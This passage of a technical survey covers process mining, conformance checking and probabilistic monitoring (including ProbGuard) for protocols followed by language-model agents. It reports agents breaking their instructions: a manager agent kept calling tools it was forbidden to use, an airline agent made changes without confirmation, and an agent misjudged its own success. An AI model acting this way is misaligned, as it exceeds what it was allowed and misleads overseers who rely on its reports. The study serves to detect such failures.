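The third result needs some caution because the researchers created the fault by changing the shipper's timestamps, and a wrong clock at the shipper would produce the same log. Firms that use this method should therefore also exchange message counters, as described for event logs, or they may argue about a delivery that went well. The logs were also artificial and clean apart from the inserted faults, so the test can't show how many false alarms real records would cause.

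The total cost the method assigns to a case can also be misleading, because the same problem can be counted twice. In one worked example, the manufacturer sends a payment that the supplier never records. The supplier's local cost includes the missing event, and the method then adds a communication cost for the same payment.

The firms disclose less than their full logs, but how much they hide depends on the process. In the simulation, the three firms had 26 activities, and their nine communication points had 18 ends, so most of the activities were probably public. The purchase protocol consists entirely of messages, so only private steps such as checking the budget would stay hidden. The public models also keep the internal steps as unnamed boxes, so a partner can see how many there are and how they connect. Rafiei and colleagues argue that partners can't reconstruct complete traces from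 what the firms share, but they don't give a formal limit on what partners could infer.

This method would still miss the early dispatch. It connects firms only where they exchange something, and the carrier and the bank exchange nothing. Both events would be in the shared log, but the joint model would accept them in either order, so someone would have to add a rule about their order separately. DecAMon's critical points could identify the events that matter. The bank and the carrier would then need to disclose only an order number and the times of two events, instead of their full communication logs.

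### Agents that use language models

None of these experiments involved language-model agents. Ferrando's AgenticRV monitors such agents but divides the work by kind of rule, not by agent or organisation.

Projection doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its messages, so the theorem and DecAMon's groups also apply to logs from language-model agents. But free text causes a new problem when each firm labels its own copy of a message. If the Buyer's software labels "That works for me" as an accept and the Seller's software labels it as an acknowledgement, the shared log will show an accept that never arrived. Structured output avoids this if the receiver records the sender's label unchanged. A receiver that disagrees with the label can log its own reading in a separate field.

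## Recovering the protocol that agents actually follow

Every check described so far needs a written protocol or set of rules. Process discovery needs only an event log, from which it produces a model of what the agents did. If the rules exist only as instructions scattered over several agents' prompts, the designer can use this model as a first draft of the protocol. If a written protocol exists, the designer can compare the model with it to see where practice differs from the design.

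The simplest mined model is a directly-follows graph. It has an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever came immediately after the first in the same case. Suppose 200 finished purchases give these counts:

| Step | Times seen | Allowed by the purchase protocol |
|---|---|---|
| request → quote | 194 | Yes |
| request → accept | 6 | No |
| quote → accept | 150 | Yes |
| quote → reject | 44 | Yes |
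| accept → payment | 156 | Yes |
| payment → goods | 156 | Yes |
| accept → goods | 0 | Yes |
| goods → payment | 0 | Yes |

A conformance check would also find the six accepts without a quote. But it would not list the two zeros as deviations, because the protocol allows the Seller to ship first but doesn't require it. The Sellers may have been instructed in their prompts to wait for the money, or the Buyers may pay within seconds. The designer has to find out which before adding a rule.

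### From raw messages to a Petri net

In 2006, Cabac and colleagues at the University of Hamburg built a chain of programs that turns agents' messages into a Petri net. It was a plug-in for their own agent platform, Mulan/Capa. The chain reads each message's type, sender, receiver and reply tags but ignores its content, so it doesn't depend on what the agents are talking about. It has five steps:

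1. **Group the messages into conversations.** A message without a reply tag starts a new conversation, and every other message joins the one it answers. The program then merges conversations that share a tag, because they may belong to one exchange among several agents.
2. **Sort the conversations by protocol.** The program counts how often each message type directly follows another, and puts conversations with similar counts in one cluster.
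3. **Replace names with roles.** The first agent to appear becomes role 1, the next becomes role 2, and so on.
4. **Infer an automaton for each cluster.** An algorithm called k-RI merges states, so that repeated behaviour becomes a loop. The arrows carry message types and roles.
5. **Find concurrency.** A modified version of the α-algorithm, an early discovery method, looks for signs in the automaton that two messages are independent, and turns the result into a Petri net.

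The second step can group unrelated conversations together. Suppose the log contains a completed purchase (request, quote, accept, payment, goods), a rejected one (request, quote, reject) and an unrelated query about an agent's address (request, inform). The two purchases differ in four pairs of consecutive messages, so the distance between them is √4, or 2. The rejected purchase and the address query differ in three pairs, so their distance is √3, or about 1.7. Any threshold that groups the two purchases would therefore also include the address query.

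To prevent this, Cabac and colleagues give more weight to pairs near the start of a conversation, because branches of one protocol usually begin the same way. If the first pair counts double, the purchases are still 2 apart, but the address query is now 3 away from the rejected purchase. A threshold of 2.5 would separate them. Even with this weighting, the researchers found the result depended strongly on the threshold, which needed careful tuning.

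The third step works for purchases because the Buyer always sends the first message. If Sellers could also open a conversation with an offer, role 1 would sometimes be the Buyer and sometimes the Seller. Cabac and colleagues warn that their simple rule may fail when a protocol has branches or concurrent parts. They considered recognising a role by the types of message it sends and receives instead.

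In the fifth step, the order of goods and payment appears to be free if goods come first in some conversations and payment in others. Payment came first in all 200 purchases above, so the chain would produce a net that forbids the Seller to ship first, making the mined protocol stricter than the written one.

Cabac and colleagues tried the chain on a simulated negotiation in which a customer, a mediator and a service provider allocate an order. The chain separated these conversations from the messages that agents exchange at start-up and recovered the correct Petri net, including the concurrency. They demonstrated the prototype on only this example and did not measure a success rate. It couldn't properly handle protocols in which the number of agents in a role varies, such as a call for bids sent to any number of suppliers.

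### Soccer robots that chose at random

A mined model can also include the conditions under which an agent takes a branch. Rozinat, Zickler and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Activity Logs Using Process Mining Techniques*, tried to recover such conditions for a team of soccer robots from Carnegie Mellon University. A central computer chose the team's plays. Each play assigned roles to the robots, such as attacker or defender, and had preconditions, such as a free kick for the other side. If the preconditions of several plays held, the computer picked one of those plays at random.

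The computer logged the state of the game 60 times a second, which produced 624,801 events over seven games at the 2007 RoboCup. The researchers treated each game as a case and each formation (the set of roles on the field) as an activity. They then removed consecutive repeats of the same formation, which left 2,183 formation changes.

Next, classification algorithms searched for rules that predict the formation from the variables in the preconditions. One rule matched the program exactly: when the other team kicked off, two robots marked opponents and two formed a wall. Another was slightly too general because it left out an exception for the team's own corner. Depending on the algorithm, the rules predicted 63% to 74% of formations correctly.

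Rozinat and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to plays that had the same preconditions, among which the computer chose at random. Their study is therefore an early case of process mining on agents that may act differently in the same situation. More data would not remove such errors, because even the best rule is right only half the time when two plays are equally likely.

However, accuracy rose above 90% when the researchers added variables that the preconditions didn't use, such as the referee's status. Because nothing known in advance can predict a truly random choice, either randomness caused fewer of the errors than they thought, or the added variables partly reflected a choice the computer had already made. Similarly, a Buyer that accepts half of all quotes at 20 euros may be choosing at random, or it may be following a budget that the log doesn't contain.

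### Mining each agent separately

A single model of a whole system gets complicated when agents work independently. Suppose the Buyer and the Seller each carry out three private steps in a fixed order. Their six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the system's log must contain enough of these for a discovery algorithm to infer that the two sequences are independent. But each agent's own log contains the same three steps in the same order every time. Separate models also show which agent performs each step, and a firm that replaces its Buyer has to mine only the Buyer's model again.

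The difficulty is putting the agents' models back together. Agent Miner, by Tour and colleagues, mines the interactions as well. It cuts each case into turns, which are stretches of events by one agent without interruption from another. For order-1 (request, quote, accept, payment, goods), it would produce these logs:

| Log | Content |
|---|---|
| Interaction log | Buyer, Seller, Buyer, Seller |
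| Buyer's log | ⟨request⟩ and ⟨accept, payment⟩ |
| Seller's log | ⟨quote⟩ and ⟨goods⟩ |

A standard discovery algorithm converts the interaction log into a net of handovers, and another converts each agent's log into an agent net. Agent Miner then replaces every turn in the handover net with the matching agent net.

In their tests, Tour and colleagues first grouped individual agents into types by comparing their pairs of activities in which one directly follows the other. Two agents are similar if one agent's pairs include most of the other's. This method would probably put b1 and b2 in one Buyer type even if b2 had never rejected an offer.

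Cutting the log into turns loses the order of the Buyer's turns, which matters in a purchase. The Buyer's net therefore allows either fragment on every turn, and the combined net would accept "accept, payment, quote, accept, payment, goods", in which the Buyer accepts and pays before asking for anything. Agent Miner seems better suited to processes in which each agent completes a block of work and hands the case on.

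Tour and colleagues give an example of that kind, an invented health check in which one doctor examines patients and others carry out tests and therapy. From 32 traces, Agent Miner produced a net with 155 nodes and arcs and a precision of 0.37. Inductive Miner, a conventional algorithm, produced one with 175 nodes and arcs and a precision of 0.16. Both nets could reproduce every trace.

Agent Miner's smallest model was smaller than Inductive Miner's on five of nine real business logs. On a municipality's log, it had 122 nodes and arcs instead of 199. Both models had a recall of 0.95 (recall measures how much of the log a model reproduces), and their precision was almost the same (0.34 against 0.35). But Inductive Miner's most precise model was more precise than Agent Miner's on eight of the nine logs. None of these logs came from software known to consist of agents. Tour and colleagues treated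 the recorded "resource", such as an employee, as the agent.

### When an expert supplies the interactions

*Discovering architecture-aware and sound process models of multi-agent systems* (Nesterov, Bernardinello and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that mines a model of each agent from the log but relies on an expert to specify how the agents interact. The expert chooses an interface pattern, a small Petri net that shows which messages the agents exchange and which actions they carry out together. The method projects the log onto each agent, mines a net from each projection, and checks whether that net is a more detailed version of the agent's part in the pattern. If it is, the method replaces that part with the mined net.

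For a purchase, the pattern would contain the five or so messages, and mining would add private steps such as checking the stock. The method therefore shows what each agent does between the messages and whether its recorded behaviour fits the interactions the designer intended, but it doesn't recover an unknown protocol.

In return, Nesterov and colleagues can prove that the combined model reproduces every trace in the log, and that it is sound if the pattern and all the agent nets are sound. A model is sound if every run can still finish properly and every step is possible in some run. For example, a model of a purchase is not sound if it can deadlock with each side waiting for the other.

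The researchers tested the method on artificial logs from 12 reference models, each with 88,000 to 182,000 events. They compared the combined models with global models, which Inductive Miner produced from the whole log at once. To measure how well each model separated the agents, they counted pairs of steps by different agents with only silent steps between them. The combined models had the same number of such pairs as the reference models, while the global models had 6 to 31 times as many.

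The combined model had higher precision than the global model in five of the 12 tests and lower precision in seven. The largest gain was in a test where two agents exchanged messages until one of them stopped. In that test, precision was 0.32 for the global model, 0.82 for the combined model and 0.83 for the reference.

In eight tests, however, the global model scored higher on precision than the reference model that had generated the log. This suggests that the global model wrongly rules out behaviour that the agents could show but did not show in the log.

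In one test, two messages could be sent in either order, but the log of about 5,000 traces contained too few variants, so the algorithm mined the messages as a fixed sequence. The agent nets then didn't fit the pattern, and the researchers had to change the pattern by hand. A designer who did the same with real agents would make the protocol require an order that just happened to appear in the log.

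### The manager that did the work itself

Running the same task many times is one good way to collect logs from language-model agents. In 290 runs, Fournier and colleagues gave the expression 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 to a system of three agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. A manager was supposed to delegate arithmetic to a decomposer, which splits up expressions, and a calculator, which has tools for operations such as addition and multiplication. The manager was prompted not to call tools itself.

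They named each activity after both the agent and the tool, so that an addition by the manager and one by the calculator were different events. They mined the log for a model of which activity follows which and a causal model of which tool calls depend on which others.

The process models showed that the manager called the arithmetic tools itself in most runs. They also contained calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the expression had none. The logs showed that the language model sometimes added its own parentheses.

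Fournier and colleagues distinguish branches where the developer intended the agents to have a choice (decision points) from branches where the agents vary because the instructions leave something open (variation points). Accepting or rejecting a quote would be a decision point, while accepting with or without a quote would be a variation point.

To tell intended choices from violations, the researchers prompted a language model to find an instruction that matched a branch. In one branch, either the calculator or the manager did the addition after the division. The model returned an instruction about the order of operations, which explains why addition comes next but not why the manager would do it. A developer who relied on this answer alone would have mistaken a violation for an intended choice.

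The researchers then gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some. The mined model showed all tool calls coming from the calculator only after they also rewrote the task and the manager's role description. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) later automated this kind of prompt repair using recorded runs.

Rare behaviour deep in a process takes many runs to find. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the branch after the division. The threshold of 298 runs for behaviour with a 1% frequency applies to runs that reach this branch, so Fournier and colleagues estimate that the agents would need 418 more runs. They tested only one expression in a toy application.

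*Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) covers a more realistic set of interacting agents, which handle orders in a coffee shop. The graph mined from 371 cases shows that an order agent passed work to an inventory agent 191 times and to a customer service agent 66 times, and that the inventory agent passed work to a barista agent 180 times. Comparing traces with the specification showed that the order agent had left out the step that calculates the total, and that the barista agent had skipped the estimate of preparation time and later remade an item. Discovery and conformance checking complement each other here because the graph shows how the agents share the work, while the specification determines which differences are faults.

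*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to recover who communicates with whom from the traces of language-model agents. Agent frameworks log in different formats and may not record these links.

If nobody has written a protocol, there may be no activity names either. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model read all the recorded sessions between users and an agent, write a shared list of activities, and use it to label every turn. Every later step depends on this list. If "I accept" and "I've received your quote" had the same label, such as "confirm", no mined model could show that a Buyer accepted too early.

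### Mining one agent at a time

The database agent in *COMPASS*, by Dorsch and colleagues, works alone. The researchers noticed that it tended to write queries straight after searching and that it stopped after ten cycles, a limit that wasn't in the prompt.

They added both findings to the prompt, as a list of allowed and forbidden steps and a note about the limit. The share of searches followed directly by a query fell from 10% to 5%. Accuracy changed as follows, measured as the F1 score of the query results. The number of hops is the number of links in the database that a question involves, and the third prompt also told the agent to alternate between exploring and querying:

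| Prompt | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Allowed and forbidden steps | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Alternating phases | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The new prompts improved results on the easier questions but worsened them on the hardest, perhaps because a fixed procedure left the agent less freedom. The evidence that the agent became more consistent is weak. The standard deviation between runs fell only from 3.3% to 3.0% on average, and it fell on just 24 of the 69 questions.

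The first comparison of good and bad runs also relied on the agent's own judgement of whether it had succeeded. With the first new prompt, the agent rated fewer runs as successes (65%, down from 69%), although its answers to all but the hardest questions improved. An agent's self-assessment is therefore an unreliable guide to which habits are good.

### Automata that predict failures

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, mined finite automata from 12 public sets of agent traces, covering tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. Their method is simple:

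1. Put all the traces into a tree, in which traces share a path for as long as they are identical.
2. Merge all the states that follow the same activity, which leaves one state per activity plus a starting state.
3. Remove every transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The automata had 7 to 43 states, took at most about a tenth of a second to build, and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces. They rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. They were less reliable when the researchers deleted one event from a trace, rejecting 61% to 98% of these traces depending on the data.

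These automata are poor protocols because each state records only the last activity. An automaton mined from purchases where goods sometimes come before payment and sometimes after would have arrows in both directions between the two, so it would let the Buyer pay repeatedly. The third step also removes rare violations along with rare noise. For example, it would delete b2's accept in order-2 if no other accept in the log directly followed a request.

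Cho and colleagues instead tried to predict whether a run would fail. Fitness distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50. Failed runs mostly used the same transitions as successful ones.

More detailed features worked much better, including how improbable each step was, how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred in each state. The AUC reached 0.94 for customer service at a phone company, 0.90 for web browsing and 0.80 for a programming agent called SWE-agent. On SWE-agent's traces, simple statistics such as length and activity counts reached 0.72. When the researchers gave a simpler classifier a fuller set of such statistics, the automaton led by only 0.81 to 0.79.

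They also built a monitor that flags a SWE-agent run after about a third of its steps. Its F1 score was 0.904, below the 0.914 that flagging every run would score, since 84% of these runs failed. At about that point in a run, the automaton's features had an AUC of 0.66, which is better than chance but too low to justify stopping a purchase.

Cho and colleagues had traces from four language models for the three customer service sets. A single automaton built from all four could follow every model's traces, which they take as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the structure more than the model does. This result is partly guaranteed, because the automaton includes transitions learned from each model. A better test is to mine an automaton from one model's traces and replay another's on it, and fitness was still 0.96 to 0.99. Failure prediction transferred less well, with the average AUC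 falling from 0.88 to 0.79. A firm that switches models could therefore keep the mined structure as a starting point but should re-estimate the frequencies.

Only one of the 12 sets is labelled as multi-agent, and all 184 of its traces come from failed runs, so the researchers couldn't use it to predict failures. The evidence on failure prediction therefore doesn't cover agents following a protocol with each other.

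The structure also leaves much of an agent's behaviour unpredictable. *Taxi* (2026) sorted the steps of four language-model agents into 29 kinds of behaviour. Knowing an agent's current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about its next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is like narrowing the choice from 18 equally likely options to 10. Knowing the previous behaviour as well reduced the uncertainty very little further.

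### Habits and duties

A mined model describes what agents usually do, which is weak evidence of what they should do. In the arithmetic experiment, the manager usually made tool calls that it was forbidden to make. A developer who had mined those runs and adopted the result as the protocol would have made the violation a rule, and later runs in which the manager correctly delegated might have raised an alarm.

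Rare behaviour causes the opposite problem, because it may not appear in the log at all. If agents take a path in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that 100 independent runs don't contain it. In the example of 200 purchases, 156 Buyers accepted and no Seller shipped before the payment. Even if Sellers shipped first in 1% of accepted purchases, a log like this would have a 21% chance of containing no such case, so the missing arrow is not good evidence that Sellers never ship first.

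Cho and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs it takes to see every transition. If there are r transitions, each occurs in at least a share p of runs, and the acceptable risk of missing any is δ, then this many independent runs are enough:

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

A log of purchases that follow the protocol has eight possible transitions, counting the first request. With p = 1% and δ = 5%, the designer needs 508 runs. But the formula doesn't cover paths that occur less often than p, and the designer doesn't know in advance how rare a violation might be.

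It is safer to have someone who knows the process review each difference between the mined model and the designed protocol. A step that appears in the log but is forbidden by the protocol may be a violation, a labelling error or a legitimate step that the designer forgot. A step that the protocol allows but the log lacks may be unnecessary or just rare. If no written protocol exists, the reviewer has to go through every arrow in the mined model, including the common ones, and decide which to keep. Only the reviewed model should serve as a standard for checking later runs.

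## Estimating violation rates when agents behave randomly

Agent b2 broke the purchase protocol in order-2 by accepting without a quote, even if it uses a language model and would have waited for the quote in 99 out of 100 other runs. Randomness doesn't change the verdict on a finished trace, but it matters when the Seller's firm wants to know how often b2 will do the same next month. For that, the designer has to use many runs to estimate the violation rate, which is the probability that a run under stated conditions breaks the protocol.

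### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent breaks the protocol in 1% of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is then 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An agent with a higher violation rate would be even less likely to produce 299 clean runs. A designer who sees 299 clean runs in a row can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, in the sense that an agent with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

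A few violations don't rule out a low rate, but they increase the number of runs needed to show one:

| Violation rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Runs needed with no violations | With one violation | With two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Ruling out a violation rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a violation. Even a rate just below 1% may be too high, since a Seller with 10,000 purchases a month could expect almost 100 violations.

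The designer has to fix the number of runs in advance. If the designer instead rewords the prompt after every violation and starts a new series, but the violation rate stays at 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten series reaches 299 clean runs. The final prompt therefore needs a separate test.

Frequent violations are easier to measure than rare ones. In Sikaroudi's airline tests, an agent made changes without confirmation in 29 of 128 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 16% and 31%.

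### From single messages to whole conversations

A low error rate per step can add up to a high error rate per run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a 20-step run right in 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%, of runs. It gets all five messages of a completed purchase right 95% of the time. To get 99% of 20-step runs right, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

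Errors are often not independent. An agent that overlooks an instruction may make mistakes throughout one run and none in the next. At an error rate of 1% per step, 99% of 20-step runs would be clean if the errors were concentrated in as few runs as possible, but only 80% would be if no run contained more than one. The per-step rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is better to measure the share of clean runs directly.

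### Shared prompts, new models and different users

Runs can also depend on each other because they share a prompt. Suppose that one in ten ways of wording a request causes the agent to break the protocol in 10% of runs, and that the other wordings never do. The overall rate is 1%. How likely the designer is to miss it depends on how many wordings the test includes:

| Test | Chance that all 300 runs are clean |
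|---|---|
| 300 wordings, one run each | 5% |
| 30 wordings, ten runs each | 13% |
| One wording, 300 runs | 90% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language-model agents, proves a general version of this result. If k runs share a hidden condition, such as a prompt template or task difficulty, the chance that all k succeed is at least R<sup>k</sup>, where R is the average success rate. The two are equal only if the success rate is the same under every condition.

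This also tests for hidden dependence between runs. In the example, 93.5% of the wordings would produce ten clean runs in a row, compared with 90.4% if the runs were independent. A clear gap like this means that the designer shouldn't treat repeated runs as independent. Repeats add especially little information at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. Running 299 different requests once each is therefore safer than running one request 299 times.

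An update to the language model can change the violation rate even if the prompt stays the same. If 200 of the 299 clean runs came before the update and 99 after it, the newer runs support only an upper bound of about 3% on the current rate. The log should therefore record the model version, and the designer should start a new count after each update.

An agent's violation rate can change with its users, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a Seller agent breaks the protocol in 0.5% of conversations with ordinary Buyers and in 10% of conversations with Buyers who press it to skip steps. If a fifth of Buyers press it, the overall rate is 2.4%. If half do, the rate is 5.3%. Reporting a separate rate for each group lets the designer recalculate the overall rate when the mix of Buyers changes.

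But a Buyer that looks for weaknesses doesn't follow a fixed mix of requests. If one wording works 10% of the time, a Buyer that tries it in 20 independent conversations has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with ordinary requests might never include that wording.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

So far, the calculations have assumed that the checker is always right. Suppose it flags 5% of conversations. Its sensitivity, the share of actual violations that it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of conforming conversations that it correctly leaves alone, is 0.98. The flagged conversations then include 90% of the violations and 2% of everything else. Solving for the true rate gives:

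true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88 = 3.4%

In 10,000 conversations, this would look as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 307 | 34 | 341 |
| Conforming conversations | 193 | 9,466 | 9,659 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Almost two in five flagged conversations are false alarms, and the correction doesn't show which.

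The result depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.98, the true violation rate would be 2.3%, and with 0.99 it would be 4.5%. If the designer estimated the specificity from 100 hand-checked conforming conversations, two of which the checker had wrongly flagged, the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The true violation rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Measuring a rate this low takes many more hand-checked conversations.

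Finding no confirmed violations is also weaker evidence when the checker misses some. If 1% of runs violate the protocol, a checker with a sensitivity of 0.90 would flag only 0.9% of runs, so the designer would need 332 runs without a confirmed violation instead of 299. With a sensitivity of 0.50, the designer would need 598.

Some checker errors come from mislabelled messages, which Bogdanov and colleagues account for within the alignment. The correction above covers errors from any source, but only if the hand-checked sample resembles the conversations in the log. A new agent with a different writing style could change the checker's sensitivity and specificity.

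### Comparing frequencies as well as paths

A violation rate measures only how often runs break a rule. Two agents can both have a rate of zero and still behave very differently, for example if one accepts most quotes and the other rejects most. *Stochastic Process Mining* (Leemans, van der Aalst and colleagues) notes that conformance measures typically consider how often each trace occurs in the log but ignore how probable it is in the model. Stochastic conformance checking compares the log frequencies with the model probabilities.

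Leemans, Syring and van der Aalst proposed a way to do this in *Earth Movers' Stochastic Conformance Checking* (2019). As *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) explains, their method turns the model and the log each into a probability distribution over traces, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the probabilities are piles of earth, the earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

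Suppose the purchase protocol fixed the order of goods and payment, which leaves only two complete paths. The model expects Buyers to accept 90% of quotes, but in the log they accept only 40%:

| Path | Model | Log |
|---|---|---|
| request, quote, accept, goods, payment | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| request, quote, reject | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Turning the first path into the second takes three edits, which replace the accept with a reject and delete the goods and the payment. Dividing three by the five events of the longer path gives a normalised edit distance of 0.6. Half of the total probability has to move from the first path to the second, so the earth mover's distance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A variant of the method that sets the distance between any two different paths to 1 would give 0.5.

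No Buyer in this log broke the protocol, because each was free to reject. Prices may have risen, or the model's 90% may have come from a month when Buyers were unusually keen. Small differences can also arise by chance. If the true acceptance rate is 90%, the share accepted in a log of 20 quotes will typically be about 7 percentage points off, which alone gives a distance of 0.04.

Suppose the frequencies match the model, except that in 1% of purchases the Buyer accepts without a quote but otherwise follows the protocol. Each of these traces is one edit away from a permitted path, so the distance is about 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A harmless change in Buyers' preferences can therefore produce a distance 150 times as large as a real violation, so the distance should be used only as a supplement to the violation rate.

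A frequency difference is a violation only if the protocol contains a rule about frequencies. For example, the protocol might require the Buyer to inspect a random 10% of deliveries. Any single purchase would then conform with or without an inspection, so we could detect a Buyer who inspects only 2% only by measuring the frequency over many purchases. The same applies to agents that are meant to choose at random, like the soccer robots whose computer picked among several suitable plays.

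Comparing frequencies works best when traces repeat. Cho and colleagues counted only five different paths in 1,824 traces of customer service at a phone company, but 1,730 in 2,000 traces of the programming agent SWE-agent. When almost every trace is unique, the frequency of a whole trace means little. The designer can reduce this problem by keeping only the protocol's messages and leaving out the agent's own searches and tool calls.

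According to a blog post from RWTH Aachen, where van der Aalst's group works, Tobias Brockhoff has also used the distance to detect when and how processes change. A firm could compare each week's purchases with the previous week's. A jump in the distance after a model update would be a good reason to measure the violation rate again, though it wouldn't prove that the agent now breaks more rules.

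### Measures based on surprise

Other measures use information theory. In a code that gives the shortest descriptions to a model's most probable paths, a path with probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. In the example above, an accepted purchase takes 0.15 bits and a rejected one takes 3.32 bits. The average over the log, in which 60% of quotes end in a reject, is 2.05 bits. It would have been 0.47 bits if Buyers had accepted 90% of quotes, as the model predicts.

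*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) turns this idea into a score for a model, measured in bits. The score gets worse if the log contains traces that the model doesn't allow, or if the model gives probability to traces that never occur. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the log. The score also depends on how varied the log is, so it is better for comparing two models on one log than for comparing two agents.

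A single number doesn't show whether the model allows too much or too little. *Stochastic-Aware Precision and Recall Measures for Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Leemans and Polyvyanyy, 2023) measures these two faults separately, with versions of precision and recall that take probabilities into account. The earlier *Stochastic-Aware Conformance Checking* (Leemans and Polyvyanyy, 2020) develops another approach based on entropy, the average surprise of a distribution.

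All these scores describe a whole log. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) points out that they don't match individual traces to the model and need a log of many traces. The paper instead aligns a single trace with a probabilistic model, which can matter when the trace is ambiguous. If a closed case contains only a request and a quote, an ordinary alignment adds a reject, because that is the smallest repair. But if Buyers accept 90% of quotes, the log may be more likely to have lost an accept, the goods and the payment, depending on how often it loses events.

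### Predicting a violation before it happens

A firm may also want to know how likely a conversation that is still running is to go wrong. To estimate this, a program can learn a Markov chain from past traces. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. Suppose 1,000 finished purchases give these counts:

| Current state | Next step | Times seen | Probability |
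|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | quote | 970 | 97% |
| Requested | accept | 30 | 3% |
| Quoted | accept | 776 | 80% |
| Quoted | reject | 194 | 20% |
| Accepted | payment | 776 | 96.3% |
| Accepted | closed without payment | 30 | 3.7% |

To find the chance that a purchase ends without a payment that is due, the program works backward:

- From "accepted", the chance is 3.7%.
- From "quoted", it is 0.80 × 3.7% = 3.0%.
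- From "requested", it is 0.97 × 3.0% + 0.03 × 3.7% = 3.0%.

If the protocol allowed repeated rounds of quotes, the chain would contain a loop and the program would solve a set of equations instead. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between ordinary states, and let b contain each state's probability of going directly to the bad state. The chances h of ever reaching the bad state are then:

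h = (I − Q)<sup>−1</sup> b

The overall result of 3.0% matches a direct count, since 30 of the 1,000 Buyers never paid. Unlike the direct count, the chain also gives a risk for each stage of a conversation.

However, these risks can be badly wrong. Suppose the 30 Buyers that never paid were the same 30 that accepted without a quote. The risk of not paying would then be 0% for Buyers that accepted with a quote and 100% for those that accepted without one. The chain gives both groups a risk of 3.7%, because its single "accepted" state doesn't record whether the Buyer received a quote. Splitting this state into "accepted with a quote" and "accepted without a quote" would fix the problem.

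### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses such a chain to step in before an agent does something unsafe. Dantas and colleagues found no other probabilistic method among the 38 studies they surveyed. They consider this a gap because language-model agents behave randomly.

ProbGuard defines a state by which of an expert's chosen statements are true, rather than by the last activity. For a household robot, the statements could be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away too long". For a purchase, they could be "the Buyer has a quote", "the Buyer has accepted" and "the Buyer has paid". These purchase states separate Buyers that accepted with a quote from those that accepted without one. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.

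ProbGuard then counts the transitions in recorded runs and smooths the results. Without smoothing, any step missing from the sample would have a probability of zero. The formula adds α to the count of every possible transition, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues set α to 1:

P(next state j | current state i) = (n<sub>ij</sub> + α) / (n<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub>α)

Here n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of observed transitions from i to j, n<sub>i</sub> is the total number of transitions from i, and k<sub>i</sub> is the number of states that can follow i, including those the protocol forbids. Suppose 50 requests all led to a quote, but an accept was also possible. The estimated chance of an accept without a quote is then 1/52, or 1.9%. If the expert ruled out this step because the protocol forbids it, the chain would give the violation a probability of zero.

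With 30 requests, the same smoothing would give an estimate of 3.1% even if no Buyer had skipped the quote. A cautious estimate may be useful in a monitor, but for rare violations in small samples it mostly reflects the smoothing and shouldn't be reported as the agent's measured violation rate.

During a run, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Looking up precomputed probabilities takes less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

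Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also give an error guarantee. With enough traces, the probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true one, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ:

Pr( |P<sub>learned</sub> − P<sub>true</sub>| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces. For driving, smoothing made the requirement impractical, so they dropped smoothing and accepted a narrower guarantee, which would have needed 185 to 1,016 traces. They used 30 traces per scenario in both settings because they wanted to know whether the monitor is useful with little data, so their results don't carry the guarantee. An error of 10 percentage points would also be far too large for deciding whether a violation rate is below 1%. Reducing the error to one point could take up to 100 times as many traces.

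The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by now. ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed fewer tasks:

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
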